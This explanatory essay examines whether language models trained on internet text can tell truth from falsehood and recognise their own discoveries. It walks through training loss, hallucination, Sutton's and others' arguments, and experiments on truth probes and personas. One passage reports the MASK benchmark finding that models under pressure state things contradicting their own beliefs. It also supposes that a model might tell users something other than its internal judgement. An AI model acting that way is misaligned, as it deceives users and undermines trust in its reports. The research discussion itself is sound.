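# Can a language model trained on internet text recognise its own discoveries and tell truth from falsehood?

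## What would it mean for a language model to recognise a truth or a discovery?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text will continue by training on a very large collection of text. Such models power chat assistants like ChatGPT. Most of the training text comes from the internet, which includes textbooks and encyclopaedia articles as well as novels, jokes, honest mistakes and conspiracy theories, and very little of it is labelled to show which is which. People now bring research questions to these models, so it matters whether a model can tell when something it has written is true, and when it is also new. One sceptical argument is that it cannot, because training gives a model a way to produce statements but no way to evaluate them.

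### Predicting the next word

Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Some invented figures: 0.70 for "Canberra", 0.20 for "Sydney", 0.05 for "Melbourne", and 0.05 spread over everything else. The program picks a word, typically at random in proportion to these numbers, adds it to the text and predicts again. (The "words" are often fragments of words, known as tokens.)

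During training, the next word in the passage is already known. The model's penalty, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. If the passage continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. If it continues with "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Sydney" more likely next time. It does this even though the passage is wrong, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the next word.

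Training aims to minimise the cross-entropy, L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], where x is a text drawn from the training distribution p, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E is the average over such texts. The loss is lowest when p̂ equals p. Suppose that 70% of otherwise similar passages name Canberra as Australia's capital and 30% name Sydney. A model that predicts 0.70 and 0.30 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that predicts 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss is higher, at 1.39. This example assumes that the passages are otherwise similar. Passages from an atlas and a pub-quiz forum are not, and a model that can tell them apart will predict both better.

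A model can lower its loss by learning what is true. *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that breaks off at "in the year". 1501 would be grammatical, but predicting 1776 takes some knowledge of history. A model that has learned that history gets a lower loss, as long as the people who wrote the text mostly got it right.

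Training a model on error-free text would not be enough to make its output true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the errors of a model that fits its training distribution well, even when that distribution contains no errors. For example, if someone's date of birth appears only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, there is no pattern from which to work it out, and a model that has learned what birthdays look like will put probability on many plausible dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from this training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A model could avoid such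 errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would then fit the training text badly.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, drew the stronger conclusion that a bare model has no notion of truth, because it has no access to anything outside the text against which to measure its words. For the model, completing "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is the same operation as completing "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", although one answer depends on the real world and the other on a novel. He did not test this argument by measuring what goes on inside a model. The loss determines what training rewards, but not which internal mechanisms training produces. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answers are accurate, though how good those signals are is an empirical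 question.

### Base models, assistants and reasoning systems

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first stage, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the model according to what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they use tasks such as mathematics and programming, where they can reward correct answers. Only this last method ties the reward directly to correctness, and it works only where somebody can check the answer. Human raters can also reward true answers, but they reward the answers they prefer, which may be wrong.

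Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces the errors a base model copies from its sources, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A finding about a base model may therefore not hold for the assistant made from it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) objects that people had read his earlier paper as dismissing the whole technology. He calls the bare model "hardly an interesting case" and is far more interested in the conversational agent that developers build around it.

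Models also differ in how much reasoning they do before answering. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answers immediately says "sugar cube" and then explains, line by line, why a sugar cube fits. A reasoning model, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and chooses coffee beans. Producing candidates and rejecting some of them looks at least like evaluation. The effect can be large on tasks that look easy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" every time. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

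Developers can also add tools, such as web search, a calculator, or software that runs programs. The question is then about the whole system, of which the model is one part. The claim that "language models can't tell true from false" could refer to a base model's probability for a sentence, an assistant's first reply, or an hour of reasoning with a search engine, and whether it is true could easily depend on which is meant.

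### Five abilities and one conjecture

Suppose a model is asked for new conjectures about whole numbers and prints 1,001. A thousand are false because each fails for some number, perhaps a very large one. The remaining conjecture is correct, but nobody has proved it.

Stating a truth is a very small achievement for a language model. In practice, language models give every word in their vocabulary a probability above zero, as Serrano and colleagues mention in a note, so any statement that can be written with that vocabulary has some chance of appearing. A program that shuffled mathematical symbols would also eventually produce a true statement.

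Telling the correct conjecture from the false ones is far harder, and harder than common test scores suggest. A model that accepts 90% of true statements and wrongly accepts only 5% of false ones would score 92.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. Applied to the list, it would accept about fifty false conjectures and have a 90% chance of accepting the correct one, so a conjecture that it accepts has less than a 2% chance of being correct. Even if it wrongly accepted only one false statement in a thousand, that chance would be just under half. Discovery usually involves many wrong candidates for each right one, as in this list, whereas experiments usually test models on similar numbers of true and false statements.

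Philosophers have a related worry about lucky guesses. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), a paper that applies philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models, discusses the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is simply true belief. For Sartwell, a lucky guess is not knowledge because a guess is not a belief. Nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without holding related beliefs. In the paper's simplest definition, a model believes a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence. On that definition alone, a model that was confident of all 1,001 conjectures would believe the correct one, but this would help nobody, so its confidence in the other thousand has to count too.

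To know that the conjecture is new, a model must separately compare it with what people have already written. It could judge the conjecture correct but mistake it for a textbook theorem, or it could announce a result as new when it was published decades ago in a journal missing from the training text. Novelty also doesn't indicate truth here, since most of the thousand false conjectures are presumably new too.

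Justifying the conjecture would mean proving it or, short of that, giving evidence such as a long search that finds no counterexample. A mathematician may be good at picking out true conjectures years before proving any of them, and a model could in principle also pick out true conjectures that it can't prove. Conversely, a model that can't pick them out could generate attempted proofs until one passed a mechanical check. And a proof that supports the conjecture need not be what led the model to write the conjecture down.

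The last consideration is value. Multiplying two random forty-digit numbers gives a result that is true, almost certainly new, and easy to justify, but nobody wants it. Whether the conjecture is more valuable depends on what would follow from it and on what mathematicians have been trying to find out, and neither is visible in the statement itself.

A model that recognises a discovery has to judge its truth, novelty and worth, while a justification gives other people grounds to accept it. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the rest. Tools also make it harder to decide how much credit the model deserves. A short program that tests conjectures on the first million numbers might rule out most of the false ones in seconds, and the credit for recognising the conjecture that remains would then belong partly to the program.

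### Three meanings of "true"

An experiment on whether models track truth needs a list of statements that someone has labelled true or false. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) points out that "ground truth" in machine learning is usually defined functionally, as the labels in a dataset. People tend to choose those labels by consulting reference works, so a statement labelled true is, strictly, one that most of the sources consulted agree on.

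Being the most frequent version in the training text is a third property, different from both. One website's error, copied ten thousand times, is frequent but still has only one source. The 2021 catalogue gives "pigs fly" as an example of a phrase that may appear often but is false. It also reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, often answered factual questions with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rarer one, such as a small town in Namibia.

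The capital of Australia is a poor test because the correct answer is mostly also the agreed and frequent one, so a model that had learned only to repeat the majority would pass. If the same model were given the geology published before 1930 and asked whether continents move, it would answer no, as would most geologists of the time. The lone correct conjecture is a clearer case, because no source agrees with it, it hardly appears in the text, and it differs from the other thousand only in being correct. An experiment in which the three properties always coincide cannot show which one a model follows, so it cannot settle whether the model could recognise a discovery.

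Separating a preference for truth from a preference for frequent answers takes care even in mathematics, where correctness is not in dispute. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments with small models trained from scratch on text that solves the same problems both rightly and wrongly. The usual test in such work compares the probability a model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one particular wrong one. If half the solutions in the training text are right and the other half are split equally among ten different mistakes, the right answer is ten times as frequent as any single mistake, so a model that only reproduces frequencies will favour it in every comparison. In this kind of test, models with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of comparisons. Against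 all the wrong solutions combined, the correct one held 59.0% of the probability. This is a much weaker preference for the correct answer, and smaller models trained on the main set of texts showed none.

There is weak evidence that larger models internally distinguish truth from popularity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. A second probe, trained to distinguish false claims that people of a past era believed from false claims they didn't, picked up a nearly unrelated signal. However, the paper warns that its truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether it is true.

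### Truthfulness and honesty

A model's output can also differ from what the model, in some sense, believes. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. But a system that believed all thousand false conjectures and stated them would be perfectly honest and still badly wrong. A system that believed nothing and stated nothing would meet all three conditions, so a useful standard must also require some answers.

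"Believes" is an awkward word to apply to a language model. Evans and colleagues suggest saying that a system has a belief if that belief predicts its behaviour where it acts competently and corresponds to the computations behind that behaviour. They thought it unclear whether the models of 2021 had any beliefs in this sense. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a measurable substitute. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model under pressure, for instance by giving it a task that a false statement would help it complete, and checked whether it contradicted that answer.

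Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. In a set of 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are now several generations old, but the result shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. The result doesn't bear on discovery, because the study used only verifiable facts and avoided anything widely debated. Ren and colleagues also count a model as believing the majority view if it consistently repeats that view.

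Whether a model asserts the correct conjecture is therefore weak evidence of whether it has recognised it as correct. If human raters had penalised a model for contradicting accepted opinion, it might single out the correct conjecture by some internal measure and still tell the user that all 1,001 were doubtful. Another model might assert the correct one with great confidence, but only because it asserts all of them that way.

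## Why might a model produce a true and new statement without recognising it?

The sceptical argument is easier to examine as a list of steps.

1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how text continues, and that text mixes true and false claims, mostly without labels.
2. The program picks words partly at random, so the model will sometimes produce a statement that is true and that nobody has written before.
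3. To recognise this statement, the model must reliably pick it out from the false or already known statements that it might have produced instead.
4. Picking it out takes some way of evaluating statements other than how well they fit the training text.
5. Pretraining gives the model no such way.
6. So the model can produce a discovery without being able to recognise it.

Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2, and step 3 only defines "recognise". Step 4 is doubtful because how well a claim fits the training text may itself be evidence of whether it is true. A false claim about how steel behaves conflicts with much accurate text about bridges, and a model that has learned from that text could assign the claim a low probability. Step 5 is doubtful because a model could learn to evaluate claims just because this helps it predict text, even if nobody rewarded it directly for doing so. Step 5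 also covers only pretraining, so a model that has had further training, or that can run a program to test its answers, needs a separate argument.

### Evaluation while the model runs

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his part in inventing reinforcement learning, defended something close to step 5 in a talk in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention: a system generates different options, tests them, and keeps the ones that work. Natural selection and the scientific method both follow this pattern. A language model generates plenty of variation, but Sutton thinks that learning from examples of what people wrote leaves it unable to evaluate its output when it runs. Without evaluation, it has no basis for keeping one idea and dropping another, so when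 it produces a good new idea, the idea is lost.

Sutton treats recognition as part of discovery, and says in *AI Creativity and Discovery* that even creativity requires "a recognition of value". On this view, a model that prints one correct conjecture among a thousand false ones has discovered nothing. If a mathematician picks out the correct one, the model and the mathematician have made the discovery together. Sutton says much the same about people who ask for several generated pictures and choose the best.

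Sutton also makes a bolder claim, that such a model's output is either random, and therefore novel, or based on its training data, and therefore good, but never both novel and good. This seems wrong. A model that has learned addition from examples can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. The answer is new, and it is correct without being a lucky guess. Nobody would call it a discovery, but it shows that learning from examples can give results that are both novel and good. Sutton's argument about evaluation doesn't depend on the bolder claim.

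Sutton had given a deeper reason for his view the year before, in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. A language model has no goal, he said, so nothing counts as the right thing for it to say. Someone who predicts an event can wait to see whether it happens, but a model gets no feedback about whether what it said was right. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes write that its approach is mistaken and try another. Sutton answered that the model still has no real expectation about what will happen next, and won't adjust if something unexpected happens. That may be a fair criticism of how these models learn from events, but it doesn't rule out that the model evaluated its first approach before dropping it. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that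 mathematics is different, because finding a proof can be a goal.

In the talk, Sutton says that true discovery is possible for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs; and Claude Code, which writes and runs computer programs. Claude Code is a language model with tools, so he can't be objecting to all language models. The Decoder describes his target as models that don't evaluate their own output at runtime, and anybody who cites him against a system with a proof checker or software tests has misread him. He doesn't dismiss models without such checks either. He calls imitation extremely useful where it is faster or cheaper than the original, and according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

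Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, replied to Sutton that the evaluation had already happened during training. He added that AlphaFold can't recognise a good output unaided either.

Training includes a kind of evaluation. Pretraining compares the model's predictions with what somebody wrote, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a checker's verdict. Both could make a model's answers better on average without enabling it to judge any particular answer. Similarly, a student whose teacher has marked a thousand of her exercises will make fewer mistakes in the next one, but she may or may not be able to tell which of her new answers are wrong. Goldberg's first point establishes that a model could learn to evaluate answers during training and keep that ability afterwards, so we can't conclude that a model is unable to evaluate just because it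 learned from examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do learn this.

AlphaFold is a harder case for Sutton because it learned mainly from examples of known protein structures, and he says that learning from examples can't lead to discovery by itself. "Unaided" may not quite describe AlphaFold, since it attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, but it learned to produce those scores from known structures too. If AlphaFold belongs on Sutton's list, then a system can learn to evaluate its outputs from examples, and a language model might do the same. If it doesn't, he should limit the list to systems that can evaluate their outputs using the rules of a game, a proof checker, a test or a reward. Limiting the list fits the rest of his talk better.

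### A library that contradicts itself

Neuroscientist Romain Brette attributes the problem to the training text. In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, he argues that if the text contains both a proposition and its negation, for example that the Earth is round and that it is flat, a statistical model of that text will produce one or the other depending on the prompt, and will sound sure each time. Merging two confident propositions, he writes, gives "a confident contradiction, not doubt". His argument challenges the assumption that a model trained on a large body of text knows whatever the text contains.

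Brette thinks it is naive to expect that training on textbooks and leaving out conspiracy theories would solve the problem, because this treats science as a growing collection of verified statements. Drawing on philosophers and historians of science such as Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, he points out that new theories contradict the ones they replace, and that rival theories coexist in every field at any given time. No scientific library is consistent, so neither choosing better books nor using a larger model would remove the problem.

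He is right that the wording will sound confident. People on flat-earth forums rarely attach probabilities to their claims, and a model that imitates them will sound just as certain. But the model may still divide its probability between the two answers, as it did between Canberra and Sydney. This is a kind of doubt, although it measures only how often people write each answer. A reader can't see it in a single reply, but can by asking the question fifty times and comparing the replies.

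The answer's dependence on the prompt is a weakness, but it could also be useful. If a model calls the Earth flat only when the prompt resembles a flat-earth forum, it has learned something about who says what, and that could help it sort reliable text from unreliable text.

Scientific writing also gives reasons for accepting or rejecting claims. A chemistry textbook may mention phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released, but it will explain why they gave up the idea. Students learn from texts that contradict one another, and very few end up believing in phlogiston. Brette's argument is stronger for open questions, where experts disagree and the literature contains no settled answer. On those questions a model can at best report the disagreement, as a careful student would.

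His argument has a more basic limit as an account of discovery. A new conjecture is not in the library, and usually its negation isn't either, so the model has no contradiction between sources to reproduce. Contradictions matter only indirectly, by confusing the background knowledge a model would need to judge the conjecture. Consistent sources wouldn't be enough either, since a model trained only on perfectly consistent flat-earth writings would be consistent but wrong about the Earth's shape.

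Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, use the same example but attribute the problem to the learner. They write that machine learning systems can learn both that the Earth is flat and that it is round, because they deal only in probabilities that change over time. They think that thinking consists of conjecture and criticism, and that an explanation has to cover what could not be the case as well as what is. Saying that a dropped apple falls is therefore a description, and it takes a further claim, that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, to explain the fall. They hold that human minds limit the languages people can learn and the explanations they can rationally entertain, and that a program without such limits can't tell the possible from the impossible.

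This is not a very convincing argument about the shape of the Earth. Some people do come to believe the Earth is flat, so whatever limits human minds have didn't prevent it. Limits also help only if they favour the truth. Chomsky and colleagues themselves praise Einstein's account of the falling apple, that mass bends space-time, as insightful and "highly improbable", and a mind with tighter limits might have ruled it out.

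The essay's remark about improbability follows Karl Popper in holding that scientists look for powerful explanations, not probable ones. A model that judged statements by how probable they are as text would then tend to reject discoveries along with nonsense, because both are unlike what people usually write. This supports step 4 of the argument for surprising discoveries, but less so for a conjecture that is new but fits easily with what is already known. The essay was about the ChatGPT of March 2023, and it allowed that such programs could help in narrow domains like computer programming.

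### How good would the judge have to be?

If models fail to recognise their own discoveries, that would help explain a puzzle Patel raised while interviewing a scientist. He asked why the models, which have more or less memorised all recorded human knowledge, haven't connected two pieces of it and made a discovery. He said a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*, a blog post of February 2025, repeats the question. Its author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but was less sure by the time of the post.

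A model can store both halves of a discovery without connecting them. This is less surprising given how many pairs of facts there are. A model that had memorised a million medical facts would have about 500 billion pairs to consider, and nearly all of them would be worthless.

AI has already helped to solve problems from well-known lists of open questions. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts three solved that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, an old question in algebra, to which a mathematician and a Claude model found a counterexample. METR cautions that even when the prompt is very general, choosing the problem and checking the answer may involve a good deal of hidden expertise.

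A model can contribute to a discovery, so asking whether one has ever done so is no longer very useful. A more demanding test is whether a model can, by itself, generate and recognise insights at roughly the rate of human scientists. A single success is weak evidence of this unless we also know how many failures came with it, and people seldom publish those.

The list of 1,001 conjectures showed that a fairly accurate judge can still be useless when good candidates are rare. The general rule is simple. Let π be the share of candidates that are discoveries, t the share of real discoveries that the judge accepts, and f the share of false candidates that it accepts. Then the share of accepted candidates that are real is

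πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If a million candidates include 1,000 discoveries, a judge that accepts 90% of the discoveries and 10% of the false candidates will accept 900 discoveries and 99,900 mistakes. Fewer than 1% of the candidates it accepts are then discoveries. To raise that share to 90% while still accepting 900 discoveries, the judge could accept only 100 of the 999,000 false candidates, or about one in 10,000. In the table, the judge always accepts 90% of the discoveries, and the other numbers vary.

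| Discoveries among the candidates | False candidates accepted | Accepted candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 50% |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any field, but they suggest when it would help to collect several judgements and keep only the candidates that pass all of them. If four judges of the first kind made their mistakes independently, 656 of the 1,000 discoveries would survive along with about 100 false candidates, so 87% of the survivors would be real. But four judgements from the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the model accepts the same plausible mistake every time, extra judgements won't filter it out.

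A weak judge is also more useful when a reliable check follows it. The judge that is wrong 99 times out of 100 when it accepts a candidate still cuts a million candidates to about 100,000 and keeps most of the discoveries. This could save a lot of money for a laboratory that has to pay for an experiment on each candidate, even though the model doesn't recognise discoveries in any ordinary sense.

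The last row of the table shows the effect of better candidates. The judge is no better than in the first row, but one candidate in ten is a discovery, so half of what it accepts is real. Sutton allows for this when he says variation is always partly informed and partly blind, since a good scientist doesn't choose theories to test at random. Training on what people have already found out is presumably one way to inform variation. A model that had learned to propose mostly sensible conjectures would therefore need much less of the judgement that Sutton says it lacks.

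### Can a model form the hypothesis at all?

Sutton grants that models generate new ideas but doubts that they can evaluate them. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that they can generate the most important ones. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction infers that rule from many rainy days and many wet streets. Abduction starts with a surprising result, such as a wet street, and proposes an explanation, which could be rain or a burst pipe. The explanation may be a rule that nobody has thought of before. Zahavy believes that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that they are "structurally incapable" of using abduction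 to reach new premises in physics.

Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia, which is why heavy and light objects fall together. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might well have accepted Vulcan as the explanation. Einstein instead imagined an observer in free fall who feels no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this principle by simulating a bodily experience, which a system that handles only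 text can't do.

He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if it were given Einstein's assumptions. He also concedes that it could notice that the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He confines his proposal to the physical sciences, saying that mathematics would need a different kind of grounding. As a remedy, he suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene and see what follows.

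"Structurally incapable" has to mean that a model would reach Einstein's principle only by luck, since any statement has some chance of appearing. In the formula, π would then be close to zero for hypotheses of this kind. Zahavy offers no experiment to show this. One could train a model on physics written before 1907 and see what it proposes, though the result would depend a good deal on who read the proposals. His evidence that the jump needs bodily experience is Einstein's own account of how he thought, but we can't infer from one physicist's introspection how a machine could reach the same idea. The fact to be explained, that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, was also already in the textbooks.

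*Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026), which covers a talk by Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind, reports that the best research agents can propose a hypothesis, run an experiment, read the result and try again, but don't reliably make conceptual leaps. It also reports that they stop improving over long projects, while human researchers continue to improve. Perone writes in a blog post on automated discovery that today's systems are increasingly good at recombining existing ideas, but that it is unclear whether they can change the criteria that define a discovery. A judge with fixed criteria could then reject a good idea that requires different ones.

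Einstein's history, as Zahavy tells it, also shows that people can be unreliable at recognising discoveries. Einstein had his thought about free fall in 1907 and recognised its importance without an outside evaluator, years before anyone tested the theory he built on it. Yet by 1913 his friend Marcel Grossmann, who supplied the mathematics, had found an expression for the curvature of space-time that was very close to the correct one. The two men rejected it because they wrongly believed that it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein defended worse equations for the next two years. He gave them up in 1915, partly because they couldn't account for Mercury's orbit, and within weeks he had new equations that could.

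## How could a model trained on reliable and unreliable text learn to separate them?

Contrary to step 5 of the sceptical argument, pretraining could teach a model to evaluate statements by teaching it which pages are reliable. A page that has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to make another false claim. A model that learns this will have a lower loss, even if nobody has labelled any pages as true or false.

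### Working out who is writing

Suppose that 80% of pages are reliable, with 95% of their claims true, and 20% are conspiratorial, with 30% of their claims true. Suppose also that claims on the same page are otherwise independent. Before reading anything, the chance that a claim is true is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

The chance that a page is reliable and its first claim is false is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. The chance that it is conspiratorial and its first claim is false is 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.14. A false first claim therefore raises the probability that the page is conspiratorial from 20% to 0.14/(0.04 + 0.14), or 78%. The chance that the next claim is true is then 44%.

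| Claims read so far | Chance that the page is reliable | Chance that the next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% |
| One true | 93% | 90% |
| Two true | 98% | 93% |
| One false | 22% | 44% |
| Two false | 2% | 31% |

A model that only had to predict whether the next claim was true would have an average loss of 0.47 if it ignored the rest of the page, 0.39 if it used one earlier claim, and 0.28 if it identified the kind of page. To use an earlier claim, the model must be able to detect whether that claim was false. It might identify the kind of page from the writing style or the website's name alone.

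Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call their version of this idea the persona hypothesis. Internet text comes from many authors and outlets, none of them right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by copying just one. But the more truthful ones may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group those authors and outlets into a truthful persona, infer from the text so far whether that persona is writing, and continue accordingly. By "truthful", they mean consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, so their hypothesis primarily concerns agreed truth.

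Researchers tested whether a model infers a persona before it answers a question. They gave Alpaca, an early assistant model, questions from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. They recorded the model's internal activity while it read each question, let it answer, and had a second model judge whether the answer was truthful. They then trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to predict that judgement from the activity recorded before the answer. The classifier reached an F1 score of about 65% on the other half at the best layer of the network. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect. The score rose as the model read more of the question. The classifier did no better than guessing at the opening instruction, which was the same for every question.

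This is modest evidence for a persona. The model had not yet written an answer, so the classifier can't have been detecting a false statement in the answer. Joshi and colleagues think it probably detected the style of the question or false assumptions in it. It may also have detected which questions were hard for Alpaca. Topic alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since the classifier did better than guessing within five of the six largest topic categories.

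Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic to find out where a truthful persona might come from. Each line named an agent and gave an equation the agent had "written". Every operation had two possible meanings (the same symbol might mean addition or subtraction, for example), and the researchers chose one at random and called it true. A truthful agent used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent at most 20% of the time.

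The training text showed three agents using all four operations and another four agents using only three, so the model had to predict how those four agents would use the remaining operation. In one version of the text, two of the first three agents were truthful about every operation and the other was untruthful about every operation. The model then predicted that an agent who had been truthful about three operations would be truthful about the fourth, and that an agent who had been untruthful would remain untruthful.

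In the other version, each of the first three agents was truthful about only two operations, with little overlap between them. The text still contained the true meaning of every operation, but no group of agents was truthful about all of them. The model's predictions followed no clear pattern. It even predicted that the most truthful of the four new agents would get the last operation wrong, apparently because the agent it most resembled got it wrong.

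These models therefore generalised truthful behaviour only when the true statements in their training text came from sources they could recognise as similar. Real text is harder because nobody attaches a reliable name to every sentence. Real text also falls somewhere between the two versions, since a good physicist may write nonsense about nutrition.

### Do false claims keep company?

A formal style is an unreliable clue, because people can write nonsense formally. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. If this is right, a model that has learned some facts can use them to estimate how reliable the rest of the page is, even without any difference in style.

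They tested the hypothesis on a dataset in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned in an article happened. Of the 71,274 events for which the annotators' verdict was certain, 2.09% were false. If false events were distributed randomly, both events in a pair would be false about 0.044% of the time. Among pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

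This is much weaker support than it seems. The texts that Ravfogel and colleagues call news articles are Wikipedia articles, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, had collected for research on detecting events. More seriously, the annotators used only the text in front of them, not outside knowledge (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024, *MAVEN-FACT*), so an event marked as false is one that didn't happen according to the article. An article about a cancelled concert tour could contain a dozen such events without a false sentence. The test shows that events that didn't happen cluster in the same articles, which is little evidence that false claims do.

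Research on conspiracy theories is more relevant. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* compares comments from online arguments about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Comments that favoured a conspiracy mentioned other conspiracy theories as true about six times as often as comments that favoured the conventional account (0.12 against 0.02 mentions per comment). Even so, most comments that favoured a conspiracy contained no such clue.

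According to the paper *Still very much dead and alive*, belief in one conspiracy theory predicts belief in others, including fictitious ones and ones that contradict each other. False claims can therefore cluster by author without being consistent with each other. But honest mistakes, like a wrong date in a good encyclopaedia, are probably spread much more evenly, so a model could learn little about them from the claims that appear alongside them.

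### From memorised facts to a signal for truth

Ravfogel and colleagues also asked whether clustering alone would make a network track truth. They built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "the capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program generating the text picks both at random from the full list of attributes. True and false texts otherwise look alike, so the only clue to whether the second attribute will be correct is whether the first one was.

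Suppose that a model has memorised all the correct attributes but ignores this clue. If the list of attributes is very long, the best it can do is give the correct second attribute a probability of ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ over the others. In a true text, its loss is −ln ρ, while a model that used the clue would have no loss at all. In a false text, both models have to spread their probability over the whole list. But the model that ignores the clue has only 1 − ρ to spread, which costs it an extra −ln(1 − ρ). On average, using the clue saves

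H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

This saving is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. It reaches its maximum, 0.69, at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiments, it is 0.056, about a twelfth as much. More than four-fifths of that comes from the 1% of texts that are false, because a model that doesn't use the clue gives a high probability to the wrong answer on them.

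The researchers could trace how the simplest version of the network used the clue. Like other transformers (the type of network behind most current language models), it represents each position in the text by a list of numbers, called a vector. When the network predicts the second attribute, the vector it uses includes contributions from the first subject and its attribute. "The capital city of France" adds a component for the network's predicted answer, Paris. The attribute that follows subtracts a component for itself. If that attribute is Paris, the two contributions tend to cancel, leaving a shorter vector than if it is Rome.

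The next step is normalisation, a standard operation that rescales every vector to the same length. This boosts what is left in a short vector more than what is in a long one. The component for "British" therefore ends up larger in a true text than in a false one, so the network predicts "British" with more confidence in the true text and spreads its probability more widely in the false one.

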